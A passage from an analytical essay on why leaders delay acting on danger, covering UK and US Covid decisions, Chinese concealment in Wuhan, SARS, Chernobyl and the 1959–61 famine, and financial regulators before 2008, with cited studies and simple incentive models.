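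The Office for Statistics Regulation's February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, criticised the inquiry's executive summary for writing that modelling had "established" the figure. The regulator had also confirmed with Ferguson that the model changed the dates of both the lockdown and the advisory measures of 16 March. The inquiry's secretary, Connah, accepted in his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, that the wording was too definitive. He said that the academic paper had not made clear that both dates were changed, and that Hallett's conclusion rested on all the evidence she had heard.

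The regulator's second point affects how to explain the delay. In the model, the advisory measures begin on 9 March and the lockdown on 16 March. A government following this timetable would have had to start four days before the true number of cases became clear. The 23,000 deaths therefore reflect both learning late and acting late on what ministers knew.

The model also assumes that people would have responded to earlier restrictions as they did to the real ones. By 23 March, people had seen another week of reports from overwhelmed Italian hospitals, and some were already staying at home. The statistician Simon Wood (2021) worked backwards from daily deaths and concluded that infections were probably falling before the lockdown began. If he is right, the compulsory lockdown added less than Hallett supposes, and voluntary changes and the measures of 16 March did more. The case for starting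 those milder measures a week earlier would still hold.

Other critics reject the whole exercise. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson argue that the inquiry presented speculative modelling as historical fact (reported in Johnston (2026), *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) cites several cost-benefit studies, and the economist Douglas Allen in particular, to argue that the harm from lockdowns far outweighs any plausible benefit. This objection applies to lockdowns in general and leaves open whether an earlier one would have saved more lives than the later one did.

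Most of the inquiry's witnesses agreed that the lockdown came too late. One of them recalls in allAfrica's *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided* that most thought it should have started one week earlier, and Hancock three. The same witness heard surprisingly little about how to control the virus without a lockdown. An earlier lockdown was therefore the remedy the inquiry heard most about, but not necessarily the best one.

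### Explicit advice and a longer wait

By September the UK government had far more information than in March. On 20 September scientists urged Johnson to impose a "circuit breaker" lockdown. One of them, Angela McLean, did not remember him "saying anything" in response, according to *Boris Johnson went blank when scientists repeatedly called for circuit-breaker, inquiry told*. The next day SAGE recommended a package of restrictions and warned of catastrophic consequences if the government did not act.

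On 22 September Johnson asked people to work from home if they could and told pubs to close at 10 p.m. He had already limited gatherings to six people, a rule that SAGE had warned was unlikely to work. The report's executive summary, reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), describes him as repeatedly changing his mind through September and October. England's second lockdown began on 5 November and lasted four weeks.

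In March the government ordered a lockdown ten days after it understood the number of cases. In the autumn it acted 45 days after SAGE's recommendation. Comparing the delays in days is a little unfair because the virus spread more slowly in the autumn. Infections doubled roughly every three or four days in March and every one to two weeks in the autumn, so the first delay allowed about three doublings and the second between three and six. Measured in doublings, the government still acted no sooner in the autumn, when it knew more.

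The other UK governments also had advice, but used it differently. The Welsh Government heard on 5 October that it needed further restrictions and began a two-week "firebreak" on 23 October. In Northern Ireland, advisers wanted six weeks of restrictions, but the divided Executive chose four, starting on 16 October. It later extended them by a week, let them lapse for a week, and then brought them back for two weeks. Cases rose by 25% around the time of the lapse. Hallett describes decision-making there as chaotic and blames political manoeuvring, which better data would not have prevented. Cases grew more gradually in Scotland, which had brought in local measures early.

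The best defence of Johnson is that he had to judge not only the size of the danger but also the costs of a lockdown and whether people would accept another one. The British economy had shrunk by about a quarter between February and April. SAGE conceded that its proposals would do further economic harm, and a journalist quoted in The Week thought the economic argument had simply won. The scientists at the 20 September meeting also disagreed. Those Johnson had invited included Heneghan and Sunetra Gupta, two Oxford academics who opposed another lockdown, and Anders Tegnell, who had led Sweden's less restrictive response.

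The benefits of a circuit breaker were uncertain too. SAGE estimated that two weeks of restrictions as strict as those of late May might delay the epidemic by about 28 days. Such a delay helps a great deal if a vaccine is coming, because people who avoid infection in October may be protected by spring, but it helps less if they will catch the virus later anyway. The first results showing that a vaccine worked well came on 9 November, four days after England's lockdown began. The firebreak in Wales tested the idea, though late, and infections there rose steeply again within weeks. Hallett attributes the high death rate in Wales that autumn partly to relaxing restrictions too quickly.

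Uncertainty about costs and benefits would justify some hesitation, but it does not explain why the government chose measures that SAGE expected to fail. Such restrictions also hurt pubs and shops, and England still went into lockdown. Political pressure is a better explanation, and it seems to have come more from Johnson's party than from the public. Opinion polls generally showed majorities in favour of tighter rules, but many of his own MPs opposed them, and 55 Conservatives voted against his system of local restrictions on 1 December.

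On 15 October Johnson told his aides in a private message that the median age of those dying was over 80, and that he no longer believed the warnings about an overwhelmed NHS. Dominic Cummings, his former chief adviser, gave the message to the BBC the following year. The doubt about the NHS is an epistemic cause, since Johnson had the warnings and disbelieved them. The remark about age suggests that he was also giving the deaths less weight, so more data from SAGE would not have been enough to make him act, even if it had convinced him that the warnings were right. He was perhaps in the bottom right-hand cell of the simple model's table, where a decision-maker underestimates the danger and counts only part of the loss.

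The advisers had also lost some credibility. On 21 September Vallance showed on television how cases could reach about 50,000 a day by mid-October if they kept doubling every week. Reported cases in mid-October were less than half that, which gave people who disliked the advice a reason to doubt the next forecast. But infections were rising fast, and many went undetected.

Late in 2020 all four governments were slow again, responding late to the more transmissible Alpha variant and pressing on with plans to relax the rules for Christmas. They did better in spring 2021, when the Delta variant appeared and they delayed lifting restrictions to give the vaccination programme time. They had learned from experience, but vaccination had also made waiting worthwhile, because people could now gain lasting protection during a few more weeks of restrictions. We therefore can't conclude that experience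 alone changed their behaviour.

### What the Woodward recordings show

In the United States, the most discussed evidence comes from President Donald Trump's recorded interviews with the journalist Bob Woodward for *Rage* (2020). On 7 February 2020, Trump told Woodward that the virus travelled through the air and was deadlier than even a severe flu. On 26 February, he told the public that the country's 15 cases would soon be close to zero. On 9 March, he compared the 22 American deaths so far with the tens of thousands that flu causes in a typical year, and said that nothing shuts down for flu. On 19 March, he told Woodward, "I wanted to always play it down", and said he did not want to create a panic.

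The recordings make it hard to argue that Trump compared the virus with flu because he thought the two were equally dangerous. They are weaker evidence that he expected a disaster in the United States. The harm from an epidemic depends on how far the virus spreads as well as how deadly it is, and in the February interview he also said he thought China's leader, Xi Jinping, would have the outbreak in good shape. He could have thought the virus deadly and still expected it to stay mostly in China. Trump also knew he was speaking to an author writing a book, so the recordings are not private in the way that minutes or messages between colleagues are.

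Trump's motive is even harder to establish. Many leaders would say they wanted to prevent panic, and some would be telling the truth. But Trump was also seeking re-election in November, and on 24 February he tweeted that the virus was under control and that the stock market was starting to look very good. Fear of panic and fear of falling share prices would both have led him to say reassuring things. A leader can also play down a danger and still act on it. From 2 February, Trump had barred most foreign travellers who had recently been in China. The stronger evidence of delay is that the federal government did little to limit contact between Americans until it issued distancing guidelines on 16 March.

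Trump's actions at the end of March show more directly how he responded to information. On 24 March he said he wanted the country open again by Easter, 12 April. Five days later, after his health advisers showed him projections of deaths, he extended the guidelines to 30 April. He cited an estimate of 2.2 million deaths if the country did nothing, the figure in the Imperial report. But *The New York Times* reported that his political advisers had also shown him polls in which voters preferred keeping the restrictions to reopening early. The forecast and the polls both gave him reason to extend the guidelines, so either could have changed his mind. He did not stay cautious for long. On 16 April his administration published the conditions that states should meet before reopening, and the next day he called on Twitter for the "liberation" of Michigan, Minnesota and Virginia, all of which had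 Democratic governors.

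## How much delay comes from officials hiding bad news?

Trump knew the virus was deadly and played it down to the public. Officials can also play a danger down to their own superiors, as the UK health department did when it exaggerated its ability to cope. The leader who has to decide then really does not know the facts, because the people below him had an incentive to hide them.

### How bad news gets lost on the way up

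Suppose a city health official hears of several cases of an unusual pneumonia. Most such clusters come to nothing. If she reports this one, she expects a penalty of 5, because her superiors may blame her for causing a panic. If she keeps quiet and the outbreak grows, the penalty is 40, but she thinks the chance of that is only 10%. Her expected penalty for silence is 4, which is less than 5, so she keeps quiet.

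A penalty of 100 would raise the expected penalty for silence to 10, and she would report the cases. But the same penalty would discourage an official who has already kept quiet for a week from confessing, because confessing would bring the penalty for certain, while staying silent would bring it only if the outbreak grew. Making reporting less damaging to officials avoids this problem.

Most officials don't hide everything, but partial concealment at several levels can still delay a response. Suppose a hospital, a city, a province and a ministry each pass on 70% of the cases they hear about. The national leadership then learns of about 24 of every 100 cases. If it waits for 100 reported cases before acting, there will really be about 416, which makes the response about two weeks late if cases double every week.

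A leader who suspects that officials report only a quarter of cases can multiply their figures by four. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes a model by Canice Prendergast in which a worker tells his supervisor what she wants to hear. Some information is lost, but a rational supervisor allows for the flattery, so it does not systematically bias her decisions. In practice she may not know how much to allow for, because some subordinates exaggerate far more than others. Multiplying also does not help when officials report no cases.

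### Wuhan from 30 December to 20 January

On 30 December 2019, Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department of Wuhan Central Hospital, received a patient's laboratory report that read "SARS coronavirus" and sent a picture of it to another doctor. That evening Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital, warned his former classmates in a private chat group. The hospital reprimanded Ai, and on 3 January the police made Li sign a statement that he had spread false rumours.

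Two accounts let us compare what officials knew over the next three weeks with what they said in public. *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021) gives a chronology by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the global response for the World Health Organization (WHO). *China didn’t warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (2020), an Associated Press investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, is based on leaked Chinese documents.

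| Date | Inside the system | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals two urgent notices about an unexplained pneumonia | Copies of the notices leak online |
| 31 December | A substantial minority of known patients have no link to the seafood market that officials suspect | The commission announces 27 cases and says it has no clear evidence of spread between people |
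| 2 January | The Wuhan Institute of Virology has sequenced almost the whole genome | National television reports the punishment of eight doctors for "rumor-mongering" |
| 11 January | Wuhan receives its first test kits | Scientists publish a draft of the genome |
| 13 January | Leaders in Beijing start to recognise a possible pandemic | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 14 January | China's top health official, Ma Xiaowei, tells provincial officials to prepare for a pandemic | Officials continue to play down the threat |
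| 15 January | The national disease control centre starts its highest level of emergency response | The head of its emergency centre says the risk of sustained spread between people is low |
| 20 January | Hospitals have begun strict isolation | President Xi Jinping says the outbreak must be taken seriously, and the epidemiologist Zhong Nanshan confirms that it spreads between people |

Between 5 and 17 January, China's national disease control centre registered no new cases, although hundreds of patients were arriving at hospitals in Wuhan and elsewhere. The Associated Press could not establish whether local officials had failed to report cases or national officials had failed to record them. Local officials had a motive to hide cases, because the province was holding its two biggest political meetings of the year. They also required medical staff to report to supervisors before sending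 information higher up.

But the central government caused some of its own ignorance. To confirm a case, doctors had to send samples to Beijing for sequencing. The microbiologist Yuen Kwok-yung said he had told disease control offices at every level that six members of one family in Shenzhen were infected, yet the national bulletins left them out. After a case was found in Thailand, Beijing distributed tests and relaxed the criteria for confirming cases. Wuhan then reported four cases on 17 January, 17 the next day and 136 the day after that.

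Beijing had also sent two teams of experts to Wuhan, and neither found clear signs that the virus spread between people. They searched for patients with severe pneumonia who had visited the market, so they missed mild cases and people infected elsewhere. More than half a dozen doctors and nurses fell ill before the second team left. Fear probably kept some staff from speaking up, but a wider search would still have found more cases.

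Officials knew the outbreak was dangerous during the six-day delay after 14 January. Ma had told provincial officials that it was the most severe challenge since SARS and that Lunar New Year travel would spread it. The instructions that followed were marked internal, and a Wuhan district held a banquet for tens of thousands of people. Ma had also stressed social stability before the national political meetings in March. Daniel Mattingly, who studies Chinese politics at Yale, guessed that leaders wanted to wait and see.

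Some experts defended the delay. Ray Yip, who once ran the US CDC's office in China, thought that officials were doing the right thing in private and that six days was not unreasonable. The epidemiologist Benjamin Cowling pointed out that a premature alarm can make the public less willing to respond to the next one. That may justify a few days of checking, but it does not justify telling television viewers that the risk was low.

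Xi may have known about the outbreak even earlier. In a speech that a Communist Party journal published in February, he said he had given instructions about it on 7 January. This could mean that the central government knew more than the empty bulletins suggest, or that Xi wanted credit for an early response.

### How much earlier action could have achieved

Lai and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, simulated the epidemic across 340 Chinese cities to estimate the effect of acting earlier. They used mobile phone location data to estimate travel, and modelled travel restrictions, early isolation of cases and less contact between people. In the simulation, starting all these measures one week earlier would have cut the number of cases in China by the end of February by 66%, two weeks earlier by 86%, and three weeks earlier by 95%.

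These figures assume that the measures would have worked equally well at any date. Wuhan's lockdown began on 23 January, so one week earlier is 16 January, two days after Ma's private warning. Leaders had enough information by then to act. Two weeks earlier is 9 January, when Wuhan did not yet have test kits, and three weeks earlier is 2 January. Acting then would have meant closing a city of 11 million people over a few dozen known cases, with no way to test for more.

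The Associated Press reported that warning the public a week earlier might have cut cases by two-thirds. In the study by Lai and colleagues, that reduction comes from the whole package of measures, so a warning without a lockdown would probably have achieved less. The figure also covers only cases in China. Other countries would have benefited only if they had used the extra time, and they made little use of the time they did get.

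The Independent Panel concluded that information about cases had not been available quickly enough. According to Common Dreams (2021), it also thought WHO should have declared an international emergency on 22 January instead of 30 January. WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January, after China confirmed human-to-human transmission, but its members were divided. By the time WHO declared the emergency, there were already 98 cases in 18 countries outside China, yet the declaration did not prompt most governments to act. The panel called February "a lost month", according to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*. Chinese secrecy can explain some of the delay in January, but by February the danger was public.

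### SARS and Chernobyl

China had also concealed SARS. The first known patient fell ill in Guangdong province in November 2002, and provincial officials told the public nothing until 11 February 2003. On 3 April the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, said Beijing had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, knew of 60 in one hospital. He wrote to broadcasters, and *Time* magazine published his account. On 20 April the government dismissed Zhang and the mayor of Beijing, and raised the city's count from 37 to 339.

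A reactor at the Soviet Union's Chernobyl nuclear plant exploded early on 26 April 1986. The plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, reported a radiation level of 3.6 roentgens per hour, the highest reading his staff's instruments could give, so the reassuring report was partly due to a lack of equipment. The authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat about 36 hours after the explosion and announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout.

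The failures before the Chernobyl accident went beyond secrecy. In 1983, engineers at another Soviet plant found that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power. An expert group of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported in 1992 that the reactor's designers had told other plants about this and promised changes, but did not make them. Apparently many people believed that the conditions in which this effect mattered would never arise.

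### The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961

The deadliest example is the famine that followed Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly. The famine killed 16 to 30 million people, by the estimates Fan and colleagues cite. Mao had punished officials who doubted the campaign and promoted those who supported it, so provinces competed to report enormous harvests. In 1958, Jilin exaggerated its output by 13% and Shandong by 308%.

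Mao and his colleagues knew the harvest figures were inflated. In November 1958 the vice-premier Tan Zhenlin allowed for local exaggeration and estimated the grain harvest at 425 million tons, or 375 million at worst. The true figure was about 200 million. Believing they had a surplus, leaders reduced the area planted with grain and exported a record 4.16 million tons in 1959.

Fan and colleagues compared how much grain the central government decided to take from each province with how much provincial officials chose to sell back to villages. By 1959, officials in provinces where the famine was worse were selling more grain back. The central government did not take less grain from those provinces until 1961. Fan and colleagues infer that provincial officials knew about the famine two years before the central government did.

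This inference assumes that the centre would have helped if it had known. Like the researchers Manski criticised, Fan and colleagues infer a belief from behaviour, which works only if they are right about what Mao wanted. Provincial officials also lived closer to the hungry, so they may have acted sooner because they had more at stake.

Fan and colleagues defend the assumption with other evidence. The central government had reduced its demands on provinces hit by floods in 1954 and 1956, and it reversed its policies once it acknowledged the famine. Late in 1960, Mao asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Against the assumption, a few reports of shortages reached Beijing in 1959. The government told local officials to deal with the shortages and later accepted their word that they had. *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary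 Evidence* (Zhou, 2016) also describes records in state archives suggesting that the campaign's failure quickly became evident and that officials deliberately ignored it.

A third account gives less weight to lying. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* reports that food production in 1959 was almost three times what the population needed to survive, but that regions producing more food per person had higher death rates. It argues that this happened because a central planner could not easily collect and respond to new information when harvests fell. Fan and colleagues object that the system had responded in earlier years. The central government may still have been both misinformed and slow to respond.

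### Does a free press prevent famine?

Sen (1999), in *Democracy as a Universal Value*, argues that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. India had famines under British rule until 1943 and none, he says, after it became a democracy. During a famine in China, by contrast, government policies went uncorrected for three years because no free press or opposition party could criticise them. Sen says famines are easy to prevent, for example by giving poor people paid work so that they can buy food, and that governments facing elections and critical newspapers have a strong reason to prevent them.

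Amartya Sen's argument that democracies avoid famine is mainly about incentives, but a free press also informs leaders. Mao told party officials in 1962 that without democracy leaders cannot know what is happening below them. The absence of famine in democracies therefore would not show whether better information or stronger pressure on leaders prevented it.

An analysis published by the World Peace Foundation tested Sen's claim on 22 famines in Africa since independence. Thirteen occurred under governments without meaningful elections and eight under governments whose elections were not free. One, in Nigeria in 2016, occurred in an electoral democracy, and none occurred in a liberal democracy with strong institutions. This pattern supports Sen, but it is weak evidence without knowing how common each kind of government was. If democracies made up 15% of the years studied, there would be about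 a one-in-seven chance of at most one famine occurring under them even if democracy made no difference. Seventeen of the 22 famines also occurred during conflicts, which can cause hunger under any government.

Critics offer counterexamples from democracies. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, uses the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67 to dispute that a democratic government is bound to make a serious effort. *The Malawi 2002 Famine* discusses famine researcher Alex de Waal's view that prevention also needs a political "anti-famine contract", in which people hold their government responsible for hunger. Malawi had an elected government in 2002, but estimates of the deaths run from hundreds to a few thousand, far fewer than in China's famine. Whether such cases refute Sen's claim depends partly on what counts as a substantial famine.

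### A public warning in a democracy

On 25 February 2020 Nancy Messonnier, who led the US CDC's work on respiratory diseases, told reporters that the question was when, not whether, the virus would spread in American communities. She said that daily life might be severely disrupted and that she had told her family to prepare. American share prices, which had dropped sharply the day before, fell another 3%. The same day Trump's economic adviser, Larry Kudlow, said the virus was contained.

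*The New York Times* reported that Trump was furious and complained to his health secretary, Alex Azar, that Messonnier had scared people unnecessarily. Health advisers had planned to meet Trump on 26 February to recommend distancing measures. The White House cancelled the meeting, and Trump put Vice-President Mike Pence in charge of the response. Pence's office then required health officials to clear their public statements with it. In early March the CDC stopped its regular briefings for more than two months.

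Chinese officials had kept Ma's warning from the public, but Trump could not do the same with Messonnier's. His reaction may still have slowed the response by discouraging other officials from giving warnings. The federal distancing guidelines came 19 days after the cancelled meeting. But Trump might have rejected the advice even if he had heard it, since a month later he still wanted the country open by Easter.

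### Better reporting or better analysis

In each of the Chinese and Soviet cases, important information came from outside the usual chain of reports. The sources were Thailand in 2020, a retired surgeon in 2003 and a Swedish plant in 1986, and Mao turned to his bodyguards for information. Analysts in the capital could not have made up for these sources by studying the official figures more carefully. Tan tried that in 1958, and his estimate was still more than double the true harvest. Analysts help more when they collect their own data. The teams in Wuhan would have learned more by testing mild cases and sick nurses.

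A direct reporting channel can fail if local officials control what goes into it. After SARS, China built a computer system that let hospitals report infections straight to Beijing. In Wuhan, according to *The New York Times*, hospitals deferred to local health officials, who kept cases out of the system. Beijing first learned of the outbreak from leaked notices. Hospital staff need to be able to report without permission from anyone who could punish them for it, and so do employees who discover a failure inside an AI company.

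Better reporting channels would not have shortened the six-day delay after 14 January, because the central government already had the warning. An outside observer who can publish findings is more useful in such cases, since leaders gain less by keeping quiet about something that will come out anyway. Governments moved in this direction after SARS by revising the International Health Regulations in 2005 to let WHO use unofficial reports and ask countries to verify them. But WHO still could not send investigators to Wuhan without China's consent.

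## Were financial regulators before 2008 blind to the danger or unwilling to act?

The bad loans behind the 2008 financial crisis were publicly known before it began. The FBI warned of a mortgage fraud "epidemic" as early as 2004, and by mid-2006 American newspapers and magazines were reporting that the housing bubble was bursting, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011). Federal regulators had access to the same news and could also inspect the banks. Either they failed to see what the loans could do to the financial system, or they had reasons to leave the lenders alone.

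### How bad mortgages became a banking crisis

A subprime mortgage is a home loan to someone with a weak credit record. Many of these loans charged a low interest rate for two years and a much higher one afterwards, so borrowers expected to replace them with a new loan before the rate went up. If a family borrows $190,000 to buy a $200,000 house and the price rises by 10%, the house is worth $220,000 and another lender will readily offer a new loan. If the price falls by 10%, the house is worth $180,000, which is less than the debt. Nobody will refinance the loan, and the family may stop paying when the rate goes up.

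Lenders sold most of these loans to banks that combined thousands of them and sold investors rights to the repayments, a process called securitisation. Investors could buy different slices of a pool, and the lowest slices took the first losses. A slice that covers losses between 5% and 8% of a pool, for example, loses nothing if the pool loses 5% and everything if it loses 8%. Banks combined slices like this from many pools into new securities called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). Rating agencies gave most of each CDO their highest rating because they assumed that the slices would not all fail together, although a fall in house prices across the whole country could cause that.

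Banks kept many of these securities and paid for them with borrowed money. The investment bank Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of its own at the end of 2007 and owed $383.6 billion, according to *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), by a commission Congress set up to find the causes of the crisis. A 3% fall in the value of its assets would have wiped out that $11.8 billion. It also had to renew up to $70 billion of loans every day. When its lenders lost confidence in March 2008, its cash ran out within a week, and JPMorgan Chase bought it with government support. A bank in this position has to sell securities quickly, which lowers the value of similar securities at other banks and worries their lenders too.

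A regulator could know that many mortgages were bad and still not expect a crisis. To expect one, the regulator also had to believe that house prices might fall nationwide and see how heavily the banks had borrowed against the mortgages.

### Did people in the industry expect a crash?

The people who packaged and traded mortgages had better information than most regulators. If they missed the danger, it is easier to believe that regulators did too. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested whether people in the mortgage business saw the danger by looking at what they did with their own homes. It used public property records to follow 400 mid-level managers registered for a large securitisation conference in 2006, and compared them with 400 share analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. Managers who expected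 a crash could have sold a house between 2004 and 2006, or at least not bought another.

On average the managers did neither. In 2005 they bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones at a rate of 12.1 purchases per 100 homeowners, against 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. Compared with keeping the homes they owned in 2000, buying and selling over the decade lowered the managers' returns by 2.7 percentage points more than it lowered the analysts'. The differences between the managers and the lawyers were mostly smaller and could be due to chance. Large bonuses may explain some of the purchases. But in 2007 and 2008 the managers sold many of the homes they had bought in the boom, often after losing their jobs, which suggests they had expected their high incomes to last.

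Cheng and colleagues tested whether the managers thought a crash was likely and imminent. Managers who gave it only a 10% chance could still have bought homes. If they saw a 90% chance that prices would rise by 8% and a 10% chance that they would fall by 30%, their expected gain was 4.2%. A regulator with the same beliefs would have had a much stronger reason to act, because a banking crisis costs society far more than a fall in the price of a house costs its owner. The managers were also not subprime borrowers themselves, and they could distrust the loans they traded while trusting the housing market as a whole. This may explain the emails, uncovered in later lawsuits, in which people who issued CDOs described mortgage securities as garbage.

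Chief executives had even more money at stake. *Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) compared nearly 100 large American banks. If the crisis came from executives gambling with shareholders' money, banks whose chief executives held more of the bank's stock should have done better. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no evidence that they did, and some evidence that banks did worse when their chief executives' incentives were better aligned with shareholders' interests. The chief executives did not sell shares in anticipation of the crisis, and they lost heavily.

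Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) found in *The Wages of Failure* that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives at Bear Stearns collected about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. Both sums were larger than the value of the shares the executives had held at the start, so they came out ahead even though their remaining shares became nearly worthless. The paper concluded only that the influence of incentives "should not be dismissed but rather taken seriously" (quoted in Bhagat and Bolton 2011). Bhagat and Bolton studied 14 of the largest financial institutions and concluded that pay had encouraged excessive risk.

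These findings do not conflict. Executives who still held hundreds of millions of dollars in shares probably did not expect bankruptcy, but the fortune they had already collected made risks easier to take. Selling some shares is also normal for people with most of their wealth in one company, and evidence from two failed firms without a comparison group cannot show that pay caused the risks. Fahlenbrach and Stulz's test measures whether executives' interests matched those of shareholders, but shareholders in a bank that has borrowed 97% of its money can gain from risks whose losses fall on lenders and taxpayers, so a chief executive who was fully loyal to shareholders might still have gambled.

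Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, argue that false beliefs about house prices are enough to explain the crisis. They present 12 facts about the mortgage market to refute the story that insiders deceived borrowers and investors. They think both groups made sensible decisions given what they believed about house prices. A forecast by Lehman Brothers analysts in August 2005 supports this view. Gerardi, Willen and two colleagues had published it in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (2008).

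| Scenario for house prices | Probability | Loss on a pool of subprime loans |
|---|---|---|
| Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Rise 5% a year | 50% | 5.6% |
| Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

The analysts understood what falling prices would do to subprime loans, but put the probability of a fall at only 5%. Their worst case was a drop of about 14%, whereas Cheng and colleagues report that prices in 20 large metropolitan areas fell by more than 30% between 2006 and 2011. One crash does not prove that 5% was too low, but the size of the error in their worst case suggests that their forecasts were poorly calibrated.

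In the simple model from the first section, a 5% chance of losing 100 justifies spending 4 to prevent it. Lehman's own estimate might therefore have been enough to prompt a regulator to act, if the regulator saw how the losses would spread. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* replied to Foote and colleagues that home buyers are likely to be uninformed about future prices, and that other people's mistakes do not excuse mortgage regulators.

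### What regulators knew and what they could do

Edward Gramlich, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or Fed) from 1997 to 2005, worried about predatory lending, in which lenders push borrowers into loans they cannot afford or do not understand. Around 2000, he privately suggested to the chairman, Alan Greenspan, that the Fed send examiners into the subprime lending businesses owned by banking groups. Greenspan opposed the idea, and Gramlich did not take it to the full board. Greenspan later said that policing so many small lenders would have taken a huge effort and might have reduced the supply of credit to poorer borrowers.

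A 1994 law also gave the Fed the power to ban unfair mortgage lending. When the Fed extended its rules in 2001, its staff expected them to cover 38% of subprime loans. According to the Inquiry Commission, lenders changed their terms and the rules covered about 1%. The Fed did not adopt broad rules until July 2008.

Gramlich's record is weak evidence that regulators knew a crisis was coming. He wanted to protect borrowers, and in a 2004 speech he judged that the growth of subprime lending had probably been good on balance. But the Fed could have acted without foreseeing the crash, because the harm to borrowers was already visible. Stricter rules to prevent that harm would also have kept some of the worst loans out of the banks' securities.

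Fed officials learned more about the loans themselves in 2005, when a supervisor there, Sabeth Siddique, asked six large lenders how many "nontraditional" mortgages they were making, such as loans that let borrowers put off repaying the principal. At Countrywide, the share was 59%. He told the Commission that he found the answers very alarming, but that some Fed governors and regional presidents wanted a different answer and ignored much of what he had found. Regulators proposed guidance to lenders that December and issued it in September 2006, after the industry had objected and house prices had begun to fall. Siddique gave this account after the crash, so hindsight may have affected it, but the lenders' figures date from 2005.

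The clearest case of regulators knowing about problems and not acting is Washington Mutual, a savings bank that failed in September 2008. A US Senate subcommittee reported in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) that examiners from the bank's regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, found more than 500 serious deficiencies there between 2004 and 2008, but that the agency took no formal enforcement action until 2008. The agency was funded by fees from the banks it supervised, and Washington Mutual's fees made up 12% to 15% of its revenue. But few of the bank's borrowers defaulted while house prices were rising, so officials could tell themselves that the deficiencies did little harm.

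Regulators also sometimes resisted finding out more. In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked in a published paper whether privately traded derivatives needed more oversight, but proposed no rules. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a bond. Greenspan, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin and Arthur Levitt, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), publicly objected the same day, partly because they feared the questions would cast doubt on the legality of existing contracts.

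In September 1998 Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with more than $1 trillion in derivatives, nearly collapsed, and the New York Fed organised a $3.6 billion rescue by private banks. It was a warning shot, a smaller harmful event that reveals a larger danger in time to act on it. Yet the next month Congress barred Brooksley Born's agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, from acting, and in 2000 it exempted most of these derivatives from regulation.

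Eight years later the insurer AIG needed a government rescue. It had sold credit default swaps, derivatives that committed it to covering losses on CDOs, and could not provide the cash its customers demanded. Born's supporters often cite this as proof that she was right, but credit default swaps were a tiny market in 1998, and her questions might not have led to rules that would have restrained AIG. AIG had a federal supervisor before the crisis, the same Office of Thrift Supervision, so a lack of legal authority is a poor explanation for that failure.

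Barth, Caprio and Levine (2012) use several cases in *Guardians of Finance* to argue that regulators had the power and information to prevent much of the damage but chose policies that made it worse. The SEC, for example, took on supervision of the largest investment banks in 2004 but assigned only seven people to firms with about $4 trillion in assets. Barth, Caprio and Levine stress that regulators kept their policies after learning of the problems, which weakens ignorance as an explanation. But officials who knew that loans were bad may also have left policies alone because they believed banks could absorb the losses. The cases show that regulators knew about the lending, but not that they expected the banks to fail.

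### Had the industry captured its regulators?

Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the interests of the industry it oversees or adopts its outlook. *A Fistful of Dollars* (Igan, Mishra and Tressel, 2011) looks for signs of political influence by comparing American lenders' spending on lobbying with the mortgages they made. Lenders that lobbied more on mortgage issues between 2000 and 2007 made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes, expanded their lending faster and securitised a faster-growing share of their loans. In 2008, late payments were more common in areas where these lenders had grown quickly. The lenders' shares fell unusually far when Bear Stearns and Lehman failed, but did unusually well when the government announced its bailout, which they were more likely to receive.

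In an earlier version of the study, Igan and colleagues tested whether lenders who lobby are simply more reckless by checking whether lobbying on unrelated subjects was associated with the same risks. Their results held up. But they measured the behaviour of lenders, not regulators, so they could not show that lobbying changed a particular decision. Lenders may have lobbied because they hoped to take risks at the public's expense, or because they were optimistic about their loans and thought the proposed rules would do harm. Lenders with either motive would have lent more and lost more.

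*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) draws on something close to a natural experiment. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many American banks on a fixed schedule, so the same bank faces two regulators applying the same rules. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. The paper attributes the difference mainly to state regulators' concern for the local economy and partly to their smaller resources, and it found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs in the industry.

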